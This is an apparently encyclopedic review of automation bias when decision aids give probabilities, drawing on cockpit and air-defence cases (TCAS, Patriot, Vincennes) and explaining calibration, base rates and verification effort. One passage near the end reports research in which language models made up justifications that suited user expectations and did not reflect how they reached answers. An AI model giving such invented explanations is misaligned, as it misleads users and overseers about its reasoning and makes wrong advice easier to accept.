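# Automation bias when decision aids give probabilities: evidence from cockpits and command posts

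## Decision aids, automation bias and the two kinds of output

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a decision aid instead of seeking and weighing the available evidence. A decision aid is a system that gives a person information or advice for a decision the person still makes. Examples include a stall warning in an airliner, a radar console that marks an approaching aircraft as hostile, and a program that drafts a plan for a headquarters staff. The person has the authority to disagree with the aid, but has little basis for doing so if they look at nothing else.

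The term "automation bias" comes from aviation research of the 1990s. Airlines and safety agencies had automated more and more of the cockpit because so many accidents came from human error. In *Automation*, her final report to the US space agency NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka described four years of work with Kathleen Mosier on a phenomenon their two groups had been calling "automation bias". She argued that generally accurate aids remove old kinds of error but create new ones. Military analysts have since taken up the idea. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define it as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, but this definition does not specify how much reliance would be right.

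Decision aids give two kinds of output. A deterministic output is a definite statement or instruction without a stated degree of certainty, such as "engine 1 fire". A probabilistic output states or reflects a degree of certainty, such as "80% hostile", a weather forecast or a statistically generated plan. The question here is whether people check an aid's output better, worse or just differently when the aid shows them probabilities or uses probabilities they can't see.

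### Following, missing and rejecting

A commission error is following wrong advice from an aid. On 30 July 1992 a Trans World Airlines L-1011 was lifting off from Kennedy airport in New York when its stickshaker, a device that rattles the control column to warn of a stall, went off. The first officer, who was flying, believed the false warning and handed control to the captain, who aborted the takeoff with the aircraft already in the air. It came to rest on fire beside the end of the runway, and all 280 passengers survived. The US National Transportation Safety Board traced the warning to a sensor that had malfunctioned eight times before the airline fitted it to this aircraft (*Safety Recommendation*, 1993). The pilots' preflight checks could not have revealed the fault, and no fault light came on.

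The command case occurred in Kuwait in March 2003, when a US Army Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq and killed both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the battery's radar indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar emissions, coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew, who had about a minute to decide, interrogated the track by IFF ("identification friend or foe", a radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically), got no reply, and fired.

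Whether this was automation bias depends on what else the crew could have consulted. Kahn and colleagues present the Patriot friendly-fire incidents of that year as a clear example of it. The British board of inquiry identified a much wider range of causes, and some of its findings count against explaining the incident by blind trust alone. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew saw little of the wider air picture. They also lacked the codes for an unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft were using, and the Tornado's IFF had failed. The crew could still have checked the classification by waiting. The board thought the system would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's flight path changed.

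An omission error occurs when an operator misses an event because the aid did not report it. On one China Airlines flight, an engine lost power and the autopilot compensated by lowering the left wing, which hid the problem from the crew. When the autopilot disengaged, the aircraft rolled to the right and dropped steeply.

The same error can happen in control rooms. On the night of 1 July 2002 a controller in Zurich, alone on duty, failed to notice in time that two aircraft were converging near Lake Constance. Maintenance work had disabled the visual alert that would normally have flagged the conflict, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*. But he was also walking between two radar screens ten feet apart to handle an unexpected arrival, and nobody can say how far the missing alert, rather than the workload, explains the lapse. An experiment can separate the two. Skitka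 gave students a simulated flight task in which six events occurred without any prompt. Those who had a monitoring aid, and had learned to expect prompts from it, missed an average of 2.44 of the six events, compared with 0.18 for those who had never had an aid.

Complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its real reliability warrants. It affects monitoring before any decision arises, so it can last a long time before anything goes wrong. The Korean airliner that Soviet forces shot down in 1983 had strayed off course because its crew relied on wrongly set automation and never checked their progress by hand. Kahn and colleagues describe how Patriot missile crews were inclined to trust their system without question because of the Army's preference for its automatic mode, the Army's rote drills and the system's success in the 1991 Gulf War. Complacency and automation bias are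 hard to separate in practice. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, treat them as overlapping phenomena with attention at the centre of both.

The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting an aid's advice even though the aid is more accurate than the alternative. One of the two aircraft that the Zurich controller had overlooked, a Tupolev airliner, carried the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works between aircraft without help from the ground. The controller finally told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed it to climb and the other aircraft, a Boeing cargo jet, to descend. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the contradiction, but the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down, and they kept descending. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS and also descended. The collision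 killed 71 people. The Tupolev's operations manual ranked the controller's instructions above those of TCAS, so "aversion" here describes the crew's rejection of the advice and need not imply that they disliked machines.

The term fits the usual command example more loosely. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Its combat system, AEGIS, had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending. Kahn and colleagues class this as a bias against the automation, but their own account suggests that the crew, in the middle of a fight with Iranian vessels, never took in the correct information and so could not have rejected it.

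### From sensor to screen

TCAS is a good example because it has few steps and the FAA describes them all. The onboard unit sends a radio signal, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply. A computer uses the replies to work out each aircraft's bearing, range, altitude and closing speed. A simple model then projects the two flight paths to their closest point and calculates the time left until the aircraft reach it. At this stage the system has only estimates, each with some error.

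The next step is a threshold, the level above or below which a system raises an alarm or a person acts. Above 20,000 feet, TCAS issues a traffic advisory when less than 48 seconds remain and a resolution advisory at 35 seconds, if the vertical gap looks too small. The traffic advisory turns a symbol on the screen amber and announces "traffic, traffic". It is a status display, which shows the situation, and pilots should not manoeuvre in response to it. The resolution advisory turns the symbol red and announces "climb, climb" or "descend, descend". It is a command display, which shows what to do, and the crew should be climbing or descending at 1,500 feet a minute within five seconds.

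A pilot who hears "climb" cannot tell whether the estimate fell just inside the limit or far inside it. TCAS does not base the instruction on a probability either. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, an article from the US research centre Lincoln Laboratory, describes the underlying model as deterministic and notes that radar recordings show pilots departing from the behaviour the model assumes.

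The successor, ACAS X, does calculate with probabilities. Its tracker keeps a weighted set of possible positions and speeds for each aircraft, where the older system keeps a single best estimate. Engineers have computed in advance a large table that scores every available action, including staying silent. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems (2025)* explains that the table accounts for uncertainty about where the other aircraft will go and for the chance that the pilot responds late. The system then selects the action with the greatest expected value, which is the best average result when each possible outcome is weighted by its probability. According to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X (2021)*, the system issues one of 16 advisories, or none if it detects no potential collision, to avoid distracting the pilot.

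Pilots see none of this. The trade news service FlightGlobal reports that the version for large aircraft assesses millions of possible future states but presents familiar displays and alerts. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, says the same in a regulatory proposal and cites simulations in which the new logic cut the probability of a near mid-air collision by about 20 per cent. The pilot still hears a voice call "climb", so an output can come from a probabilistic calculation but appear deterministic, and the pilot has no way of knowing which kind of calculation produced it.

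The designers hide the numbers because pilots with 35 seconds left have no time to weigh them. The German investigators of the 2002 collision held that any attempt to clarify the situation after a resolution advisory would defeat the purpose of the system. The designers want pilots to obey the advisory without checking it, and have moved the checking into the years of testing before the aid flies.

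Air defence consoles apply a similar cut-off, with more at stake either way. Patriot and AEGIS can both automatically label a radar track as friend, unknown or hostile, using such features as its location, speed and answer to an IFF challenge, and the operator sees the label. The criteria behind the symbol that led to the Tornado being shot down were "very broad", according to the Ministry of Defence, because they had to cover the many anti-radiation missiles in existence worldwide. An aircraft descending to land could meet them. Kahn and colleagues also describe an AEGIS setting that removes tracks from the display when they meet preset criteria for false returns such as weather clutter. If the setting removes a real aircraft's track, the operator has no symbol to question.

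### Four forms of output

What reaches the user takes one of four forms, which differ in how much of the uncertainty remains visible.

| Form of output | Example | What the user sees of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Bare statement | "Engine 1 fire"; "climb"; a hostile symbol | Nothing |
| Statement with a confidence score | "Hostile, 80%" | One number attached to one answer |
| Forecast or range | A 30% chance of fog at the destination; fuel on arrival between 4 and 6 tonnes | A spread of possible outcomes, usually with no recommended action |
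| Text or plan from a language model | A draft order for moving a battalion | Often nothing, although chance enters at every step of the drafting |

The language model is the least familiar of these. It calculates how likely each possible next word or word fragment is, given the text so far, selects one, and repeats the process until the text is complete. Its probabilities concern the wording. The likelihood that "at dawn" will follow "the battalion will cross the river" has no bearing on whether the bridge will carry the vehicles. The finished plan is worded as firmly as a fire warning or the "climb" of ACAS X. The hidden numbers in ACAS X concern collisions, so engineers can test them against simulated encounters, but a system that generates a plan may contain no number for the chance that the plan will work.

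### What a score can mean

A confidence score is a number a system attaches to an output to indicate how likely that output is to be correct. The score may not be a true probability. That depends on calibration, the agreement between scores and outcomes. If a system is well calibrated, about 80% of the cases it scores at 80% turn out to be true. A single case cannot show whether a system is well calibrated. A track scored "80% hostile" may prove to be friendly even if the score was accurate, since about one in five such tracks should be friendly.

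How far a user can rely on a score depends partly on two conditions outside the system, the base rate and distribution shift. The base rate is how common the target is among all cases examined. Where hundreds of friendly aircraft return for every enemy missile, even a low error rate on friendly aircraft can produce more false alarms than true ones. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the situation in which people use it. The Patriot criteria were written rules, not a learned model, but they had a similar mismatch. The board of inquiry thought they should have been based on the missiles Iraq had rather than on missiles worldwide.

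Setting a threshold also means judging which mistake is worse, because a lower threshold catches more real threats but raises more false alarms. The designer makes that choice in advance when the aid gives only a bare statement, but a visible score leaves part of it to the user, who must decide whether 60% is enough to act on, possibly in a hurry and without having thought about it before.

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the aid is in the case at hand. Judging reliability case by case is difficult, as Skitka's students showed. They knew that their aid was fallible and that their gauges were always right. They even underrated the aid, guessing that about 82% of its directives were correct when the true figure was 94%. Yet on the six occasions when it directed them to do something the instruments contradicted, they followed it 3.92 times on average. A confidence score might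 help because it can vary from case to case and so mark the cases that need a second look. To be useful in this way, the score has to be low when the aid is wrong, and the person who reads it has to check the gauges.

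## What a person must check when the output is a probability

A pilot who doubts the message "engine 1 fire" can check it in seconds without leaving the seat. A real fire has other effects, such as a rising temperature, falling thrust or smoke. The pilot works out which readings a fire would change and checks them on instruments that do not share a sensor with the warning. One set of contrary readings is enough to refute the message, but the pilot has to choose the right readings, because a fire outside the engine's core could leave the core temperature normal.

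The outcome of a single track cannot show whether a score of "80% hostile" was right. A sound score of 80% allows for one friendly track in five, so a friendly track does not refute it. A hostile track does not confirm it either, because that outcome would also fit a score of 60% or 95%.

One decisive fact can settle whether the track is hostile, and an operator who has such a fact no longer needs the score. Without one, the operator must judge whether 80% is the right number to act on, which is much harder. The answer depends on how often tracks with that score were hostile in the past, how common hostile tracks are in the operator's area, and whether they look like the tracks the developers used. It also depends on whether the score already includes the operator's other evidence, and on how probable an attack must be before firing is the smaller risk.

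### Calibration takes many known outcomes

To check calibration, someone must collect cases with the same score, find out how each one turned out, and count. Suppose a manufacturer claims that labels scored 90% are right nine times in ten, and the true rate is eight in ten. A common statistical standard accepts a 5% risk of rejecting the claim when it is true, allowing for errors in either direction, and asks for an 80% chance of rejecting it when the true rate is 80%. The number of known outcomes this takes is

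n = [(1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]²

which rounds up to 86. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. For a gap half as large, a true 85% against a claimed 90%, the number rises to about 316. All these cases must carry the same score, so the labels scored 70% need their own set of outcomes.

An operator usually sees only a short run of successes. Ten correct labels in a row are weak evidence of a system's accuracy, though they may feel like proof. A system that is right 90% of the time produces such a run 35% of the time, and one that is right 80% of the time does so 11% of the time. An operator who initially thought the two systems equally likely should be only about 76% confident of having the better one after seeing that run.

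Large errors are much easier to find. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, Arthur Holland Michel's report for the International Committee of the Red Cross, cites a 2021 press report about a US Air Force targeting AI. According to the press report's headline, the system estimated its success rate at 90% when the real figure was more like 25%. Five known outcomes would usually reveal a gap of that size. A system that is right a quarter of the time gets two or fewer out of five right about nine times in ten, while a system that is right 90% of the time does so less than once in a hundred. But it is hard to obtain even five outcomes under the new conditions before anyone relies on the score.

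In combat, many outcomes never become known. A battery crew that fires on a track may identify it from the wreckage, but a track they let go may fly out of range unidentified. If officers investigate only the engagements, they learn something about the high scores but almost nothing about the low ones.

A well-calibrated score is also an average, so it can be too high or too low for every case it covers. If half the tracks scored as 80% likely to be hostile are jets, of which 95% are hostile, and half are helicopters, of which 65% are hostile, the score is calibrated for the whole group but too low for every jet and too high for every helicopter. An operator who can see the type of aircraft has relevant information that the score does not include.

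### The same score where hostile tracks are rare

The effect of the base rate follows from Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability. The rule is simplest in odds. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 80% is the same as odds of 4 to 1. The rule is then

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

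The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the evidence turns up with hostile tracks than with harmless ones.

Suppose engineers calibrated the score where 20% of tracks were hostile, so that 1,000 tracks included 200 hostile and 800 harmless ones. If 100 of the 1,000 received a score of 80%, then 80 of those were hostile and 20 harmless, because the score was calibrated. That score therefore went to 40% of the hostile tracks and 2.5% of the harmless ones, which made it 16 times as common among hostile tracks. The rule gives the same factor of 16, because the odds that a track was hostile started at 1 to 4 and ended at 4 to 1.

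Now the unit moves to a place where only 2% of tracks are hostile. Of 1,000 tracks, 20 are hostile and 980 are harmless. If hostile and harmless tracks look as they did before, 40% of the hostile ones and 2.5% of the harmless ones will again score 80%. That makes 8 hostile tracks and 24 or 25 harmless ones. The display still shows "80% hostile", but the chance that such a track is hostile has fallen to about 25%.

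| Share of all tracks that are hostile | What a score of 80% then means |
|---|---|
| 50% | 94% |
| 20% (where engineers calibrated it) | 80% |
| 10% | 64% |
| 5% | 46% |
| 2% | 25% |
| 1% | 14% |

To make this correction, an operator needs to know the base rate in the data that engineers used for calibration and the base rate in the present situation. The console may not show either, and the operator can at best estimate the second from recent traffic. If engineers have already adjusted the system to the local base rate, an operator who lowers the score again will underrate a real threat.

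### When the tracks have changed

The correction above assumes that hostile and harmless tracks each still look as they did during calibration. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, explain why a person can't tell from the score when this assumption fails. Training fits a mathematical function to known examples. For any new input, the function then returns the answer that is most likely given those examples. The fit is usually good where the examples lie close together, but the function still returns an answer where there are few or none, and nothing marks that answer as a guess. Methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs exist, but they need extra computing and expertise, and many commercial systems lack them.

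Stadelmann and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that ranks targets by patterns from earlier conflicts. It gives high confidence to a site whose features match past hostile activity. But since the developers collected the data, civilians have begun to use such sites for their own supplies. The match with the old pattern is real, so a check of the sensor data would find no fault. Only someone who knows what has changed on the ground can see that the pattern has a new meaning. Stadelmann and colleagues also describe a less obvious failure, in which a system that flags sudden departures from normal does not flag a slow drift in movements that would worry an experienced analyst.

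In war, some of this change is deliberate. The ICRC report points out that opponents behave unpredictably and deceptively, which makes training data obsolete. An operator therefore needs to know when and where the developers collected their examples, and what the enemy has had reason to change since then. A high score alone is not enough, because a decoy that copies the old pattern well will also get one.

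Distribution shift is one of several conditions behind a score. The ICRC report sorts them into uncertainties, assumptions and biases. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives commanders a shorter set of questions about a system's scope, its data and how people use it. Together, the two works name at least the following conditions.

| Condition for trusting the score | How it can fail | Source |
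|---|---|---|
| The inputs are accurate | In Iraq, US forces often located targets with coordinates good only to within 100 metres | ICRC |
| Nobody has tampered with the inputs | An enemy broadcasts fake radio signals | ICRC |
| Staff have set the system up correctly | An analyst enters the wrong number of targets | ICRC |
| The model includes what matters | A system that identifies aircraft ignores their transponder signals | ICRC |
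| New cases resemble the training data | Users apply a flood-mapping model trained on Houston in Germany or Russia | Probasco and colleagues |
| There are enough past examples | The record contains a few hundred uprisings at most | Probasco and colleagues |
| More data could settle the question | The enemy's next move resembles a move in rock, paper, scissors | Probasco and colleagues |

A person at a console can check few of these directly. The assumptions that give a measurement its meaning are the hardest to spot. As the ICRC report explains, a computer can count the calls between two phones exactly, but it is an assumption that people who call each other often belong to the same organisation. SKYNET, a US data analysis system, gave a well-known journalist a high probability of belonging to Al Qaeda, higher than it gave many actual members, based on his movements and phone use. The measurements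 could all have been correct, because a journalist who covers an armed group goes to the same places and talks to the same people as its members do.

The wording of the output can reveal such assumptions. Probasco and colleagues compare two ways of presenting the same forecast. A display can show "a 90% chance of an uprising", or it can show that unrest followed within so many weeks in 90% of past cases with the same indicators. The second version gives the reader a reason to ask which cases those were and how many there were. If unrest followed in 18 of 20 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%, and that range assumes the present case is like the past ones.

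Not every weakness matters in every decision, so the person using the aid has to judge which of the conditions could change the one at hand. In the ICRC report's example, an error of a few metres in a target's position may be harmless in empty country but disastrous in a city. The judgement depends on facts about the place that the developers never had.

### Counting the same evidence twice

An operator who sees "80% hostile" may look at the track itself for support and see that it is fast, descending and heading for the battery. If the system calculated the score from the same speed, height and heading, the operator has learned nothing new, though it may feel like a second opinion. In the calibrated example, the evidence multiplied the odds by 16 and brought them to 4 to 1. Counting the same evidence twice multiplies them by 16 again, to 64 to 1, or about 98%, and the apparent chance of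 error falls from one in five to one in 65.

Counting the sensor evidence twice can also hide a neglected base rate. If 2% of tracks are hostile, the correct probability is about 25%, but double counting raises it to 84%. Because that is close to the 80% on the display, the operator has no reason to suspect an error.

Evidence from a separate source does count, and how much depends on how differently hostile and friendly aircraft behave. If 95% of friendly aircraft answer an IFF challenge and no hostile aircraft does, silence multiplies the odds of "hostile" by 20. If only half of friendly aircraft can answer, silence only doubles the odds. The Patriot crew in Kuwait lacked the codes for one IFF mode, so silence was weaker evidence for them than for a fully equipped crew.

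Shared evidence also causes problems within the data. Probasco and colleagues describe how one sensor can flood the stream with reports from a single area, leading both people and computers to give that area too much weight. Five reports of a moving column may look like five independent observations when they all come from one drone. To detect this, a staff officer needs to know where each report originated as well as what it contains. This problem is separate from any loss of doubts as reports pass between headquarters.

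A person who approves a whole item or a whole target list relies on many outputs at once, and so also needs to know whether the errors tend to occur together. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a visual inspection model with an accuracy of 95% per image, in a factory task where one item could take up to 30 images. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in a 30-image item is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 78.5%. If every error had one shared cause, such as a dirty lens, the chance could be as low as 5%. A person can't tell from the per-image accuracy alone which figure is closer to the truth.

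### When a probability is high enough to act on

Even a correct probability does not determine what to do. Let *p* be the probability that the track is hostile, *a* the cost of acting wrongly, here by firing on a friendly aircraft, and *b* the cost of wrongly not acting, here by letting an attack through. Firing has an average cost of (1 − *p*) × *a*, and holding fire has an average cost of *p* × *b*. Firing is the smaller risk when

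*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*)

The threshold for firing is 50% if a wrong shot and a missed attack are equally bad, 80% if a wrong shot is four times as bad, and 10% if a missed attack is nine times as bad. In the base-rate example, an operator who considers the two mistakes equally bad would fire if they accepted the displayed 80%, but not if they corrected it to 25%. To justify firing at 25%, an officer would have to consider a missed attack more than three times as bad as a wrong shot.

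The rule covers only lawful options. The ICRC report notes that a detection system may correctly identify an enemy soldier whom it would be illegal to attack because he is wounded or has surrendered. A higher probability that he is a soldier does not make attacking him legal.

The rule also leaves out the option to wait and look again, which matters most for automation bias. If both kinds of error are equally bad, an operator who fires at 80% accepts a one-in-five chance of a wrong shot. A check certain to reveal the truth would be worth up to a fifth as much as avoiding that mistake. If the operator counts the evidence twice and arrives at 98%, the same check seems worth only one sixty-fifth as much as avoiding the mistake. That is a thirteenth of the check's real value, so a sensible operator who has double-counted will stop looking.

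Waiting is also risky, because a missile keeps approaching. Probasco and colleagues mention US general Colin Powell's rule of thumb that a commander should decide with between 40% and 70% of the available information, because waiting for more risks acting too late. Those percentages measure how much of the information the commander has, not how likely an attack is. The rule also sets the same range whether the possible mistake is a wasted patrol or a destroyed airliner.

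### Plans and estimates of intent

Calibration can be checked only if someone eventually finds out what was true. In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, Pfaff (2026) argues that for some of the newer aids nobody will. If a classifier, a system that sorts objects into types, labels something a tank, a person can check the sensor data. If a language model proposes a course of action, nobody can know in advance whether it will work. An estimate of what the enemy intends has the same problem, because the evidence is incomplete and the enemy is hiding it.

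Even after the event, a person may not be able to tell whether a judgment was right. In *From Reliability to Fit* (2026), Pfaff points out that a failed plan may still have been the best one available, and that a successful plan may have rested on a chance correlation. Similarly, the monograph says that an analyst who concludes, for good reasons, that a supply depot is likely to be at a certain place has not been refuted if soldiers find no depot there. Pfaff borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between puzzles, such as the type of a vehicle, which have a right answer that more data can help to find, and mysteries, such as an opponent's intentions, which may never yield one.

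Pfaff therefore questions the usual grounds for trusting a system in complex environments. Designers commonly cite four kinds of evidence: tests that the model is correct, its robustness across different circumstances, its record of success and failure, and expert judgement. He accepts this evidence for classifiers, at least roughly. For complex environments, he objects that past performance offers little assurance about new situations, and that a good record doesn't show how the system reached its answers. One well-known classifier separated huskies from wolves very reliably, but researchers found that it was reacting to snow in the background of the pictures. A record of success also encourages complacency.

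The distinction is useful but not completely sharp. Checking the label "tank" against the image catches a system that has misread the image, but not an inflatable decoy that looks like a tank to both the software and the operator, since they use the same evidence. Pfaff himself says such a check is simple in concept but difficult in practice.

Some forecasts can be tested. Meteorologists test theirs by comparing many of them with the weather that followed. A military staff could do the same if it wrote forecasts such as "70% likely to attack by Thursday" and kept a record, since by Friday it would know whether the attack had happened. Such forecasts are hard to check mainly because there are so few of them, and because old ones become less relevant when the enemy changes tactics. Plans are harder to test because a commander carries out only one and never sees how the rejected ones would have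 gone, so even a long record cannot show that the chosen plans were the best.

A staff officer can still check much of a plan in the ordinary way, because the weight a bridge can carry, the fuel a battalion needs and the time it takes to cover 40 kilometres all have right answers. A language model may be weak at these calculations. Pfaff reports that Scale Donovan, a planning-support platform sold to the US military, lacks the means to calculate movement over terrain, so the model outputs guesses for figures it cannot work out. The officer can recalculate those figures and reject a plan that fails on any of them. This is the same kind of check as for "engine 1 fire", and it leaves less of the plan to judge by opinion alone.

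Some outputs combine both sorts of claim in one sentence. The ICRC imagines a system that reports with 85% confidence that a vehicle is an enemy tank that poses a threat, and recommends striking it with artillery. The operator can check "tank" against the image, but "poses a threat" depends on the crew's intentions, and the recommendation depends on consequences that the output doesn't mention. The 85% may refer only to the vehicle's shape, but a hurried reader could easily take it as the probability that the strike is right.

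Pfaff would have commanders judge "fit" instead of reliability, by asking whether the people and machines together represent the situation clearly, produce plausible explanations and improve with feedback. Assessing people and machines together is sensible, but it still requires a record of results. Pfaff compares the standard to that of predators, which need to catch only enough prey to survive. That is a success rate, so a staff would have to count its successes over many cycles to know whether it was meeting the standard.

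### Has the work of checking changed?

Several of these writers believe that probabilistic aids have changed what a user must do. Stadelmann and colleagues argue that overseeing such a system takes judgement "rather than simple verification". Pfaff predicts that soldiers will spend more of their time interpreting and challenging what machines produce. Neither work measured what operators check.

There is a strong argument that displaying a probability only moves the threshold from the designer to the user, because alarms have always rested on statistics. Suppose, with invented figures, that an engine catches fire on one flight in 100,000, and that the detector reports every fire but also gives a false alarm on one flight in 100,000. Half of all fire warnings are then false, so the message "engine 1 fire" means a 50% chance of fire. That chance depends on the base rate, just as the meaning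 of a hostile score does, and a detector that ages or overheats also undergoes distribution shift. The ICRC report acknowledges that every output of a decision aid is uncertain, including those of traditional systems. Moving the threshold would even benefit the user, who could recreate the old alarm by acting whenever the score passes a fixed number.

The objection is right about the single case. With either kind of output, the best thing an operator can do is look for a decisive fact from an independent source, such as a contrary gauge reading for the fire warning or an IFF reply for the hostile score.

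When an aid gives a probability instead of an alarm, the user takes over more than the choice of threshold. The designer of an alarm has test results and no time pressure, and usually prescribes the response. A user who receives a score has to combine it with everything else in view. Even a user who reads the percentage correctly needs to know which base rate and which evidence are already included in it. An operator with a minute to decide cannot examine 86 outcomes as a designer can, and has to rely on someone else having done so. The operator does know things the designer could not, such as how many friendly aircraft are due back this evening, but can combine this knowledge with the score only if the designer's figures are also available.

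Machine learning also makes a system harder to check, whether or not the screen shows a probability. The ICRC report compares two missile warning systems. One applies a few written criteria, such as size, altitude, speed and trajectory. The other measures how closely an object matches thousands or millions of training examples, using millions of parameters that no person wrote. The British board of inquiry could read the Patriot's criteria and conclude that they were too broad. Nobody can read a learned model that way, so investigators and operators have to infer its weaknesses from tests. A learned system that displays only a hostile symbol is just as hard to inspect, and it gives its operator less information than one that displays a score.

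Pfaff acknowledges that even a plan officers write by hand can't be checked against a known right answer in advance. But a commander can ask those officers why they chose to cross the river at dawn, and their reasons may expose a mistake. A language model will also give reasons when asked, but Probasco and colleagues cite research in which models made up justifications that suited the user's expectations and did not reflect how the model had reached its answer. They also cite evidence that such explanations can make people more willing to accept a wrong recommendation.

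## How over-reliance arises in one operator

Operators often don't check an aid's output even when they could. The oldest explanation in the research is workload. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention. For example, an air defence operator who is also working a radio attends to the radio and leaves the automated display unchecked. If the aid then fails to report something, the operator isn't looking at the raw data and misses it too, which is an omission error. Some of this shift in attention is sensible, because aids exist partly to free operators for other work.

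Over-reliance also occurs when the operator has time to check the aid's answer. An aid often gives its answer before the operator has begun to look for one, and the operator can accept it instead of searching. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, studied this with people who prescribed medicines on a computer and could consult drug references. Fewer of them opened the relevant references when the aid was wrong than when they had no aid. When the aid was wrong, those who spent less time on the references made more errors, both by following false alerts and by missing problems that the aid had not flagged.

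An operator can open the right display without really checking the aid. Parasuraman and Manzey describe operators who look at a reading that contradicts the aid and follow the aid anyway. The operators expect the reading to agree, so they look at the number without taking it in. The resulting commission error is hard to detect afterwards, because a log of the operator's actions would show a completed check. Studies that count clicks or measure viewing time therefore probably overstate how much checking operators did.

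A run of successes makes each of these lapses more likely. An operator who has seen an aid give 200 correct answers has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong, so they check the raw data less often and less carefully. This can lead to either kind of error, depending on how the aid fails. But conscious trust can't be the whole explanation, because the students in Skitka's study underrated their aid and still followed most of its false directives.

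### The feedback loop

Parasuraman and Manzey's model combines these mechanisms. It begins with the operator's readiness to rely on the aid, which they call complacency potential. This depends on the aid, especially its past reliability and consistency, and on the person, for example their attitude to technology. A heavy workload or fatigue makes this readiness more likely to affect attention. The operator then samples less of the raw data, or looks at it without processing it. The resulting incomplete picture of the situation leads to an error only if the aid is wrong at that moment.

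Because the aid is usually right, skipping a check usually saves effort and has no bad consequence. The operator then relies on the aid more readily and becomes less likely to check it next time. Psychologists call this learned carelessness. Suppose an aid is wrong once in 200 uses. It then has a 61% chance of making no errors in 100 uses. If it makes none, an operator who never checked will have had no bad results and one who always checked will have found nothing in 100 checks, so both will have reason to think that checking is a waste of time.

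A visible failure, by contrast, makes the operator less ready to rely on the aid, and checking resumes. With a very reliable aid, such failures are rare, and the first may be the one with serious consequences. The model also explains why experience gives little protection, since experience with a reliable aid consists mostly of successes. Its weakness is that it includes many influences without estimating their size, so it can't be used to predict how many successes it takes before an operator stops checking.

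### What a check costs

*Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed published studies and found automation bias even in people doing a single task. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, had long held that it arises only when people do several tasks at once. Lyell and Coiera found 890 papers and kept 40, six of them from health care, in which participants could have checked the automation and done the task by hand. They then rated each task for verification complexity, meaning how hard it is to find out whether the automation is right. The single tasks that showed automation bias typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and their verification complexity was high.

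This suggests that over-reliance depends on how much effort checking takes as well as on how busy the operator is. However, Lyell and Coiera note that studies reported automation bias in widely different ways, and that few gave the statistical significance of a comparison with a control condition.

Two findings from prescribing experiments don't fit easily with the idea that high workload causes over-reliance. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a study of 120 participants, wrong alerts led to commission error rates of 52% to 66%, but neither task complexity nor interruptions made any difference. Lyell and colleagues also cite a finding that people who made omission errors had a lower mental load than those who did not. The second finding is easier to explain, because people who skip a demanding check avoid the effort it takes. The first may mean that the experiment varied the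 wrong kind of difficulty. A complicated prescription takes longer to write, but looking up one drug interaction may be no harder than it is for a simple prescription.

If time and effort do affect whether operators check an aid, a statistical check is at a great disadvantage compared with a glance at a gauge. Suppose two aids are each wrong once in 50 uses (all figures here are invented). The first gives fire warnings. Looking at the engine gauges takes 3 seconds and exposes 95% of the errors, so the operator spends about two and a half minutes checking for every error caught. The second gives hostile scores. The operator needs a minute to study the track, recall the recent traffic and consider how typical the case is. This exposes only 30% of the errors, because a wrong score seldom looks wrong, so each error caught takes nearly three hours of checking. Even a conscientious operator would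 be tempted to keep the first check and drop the second.

The operator may also get no hint that a case is worth the effort of checking, because a score can stay high on an unfamiliar case. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a 2019 article on medical AI, warns that a busy clinician may then fail to question a system that is usually reliable. The operator's own confidence is no better a guide. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) cites a study in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI they felt more confident and less burdened, even when they had switched from a right answer to a wrong one. The same article cites a report that automation bias is particularly pronounced in ambiguous cases, in rare conditions and under time pressure. A radar operator who has a minute to identify a rare hostile track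 faces all three.

### Yes-or-no alarms against graded ones

If checking everything takes too much effort, an aid could at least mark the cases that most need checking. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed doing this with a likelihood alarm, which has several levels for how probable the event is. In their experiment, people did a tracking task while also watching a display of four numbers for a signal. An automated monitor used colours or synthetic speech to indicate how likely a signal was. They concluded that such alarms can improve how people divide attention between tasks without necessarily adding to their workload.

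In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) compared a graded alarm system with a yes-or-no one in a simulation where people also had a second task. With the yes-or-no system, 43% of alerts were genuine, and people acted on about 70% of them. The graded system split the same alerts into alarms, 88% of which were genuine, and warnings, 29% of which were genuine. People acted on 99% of the alarms and 31% of the warnings.

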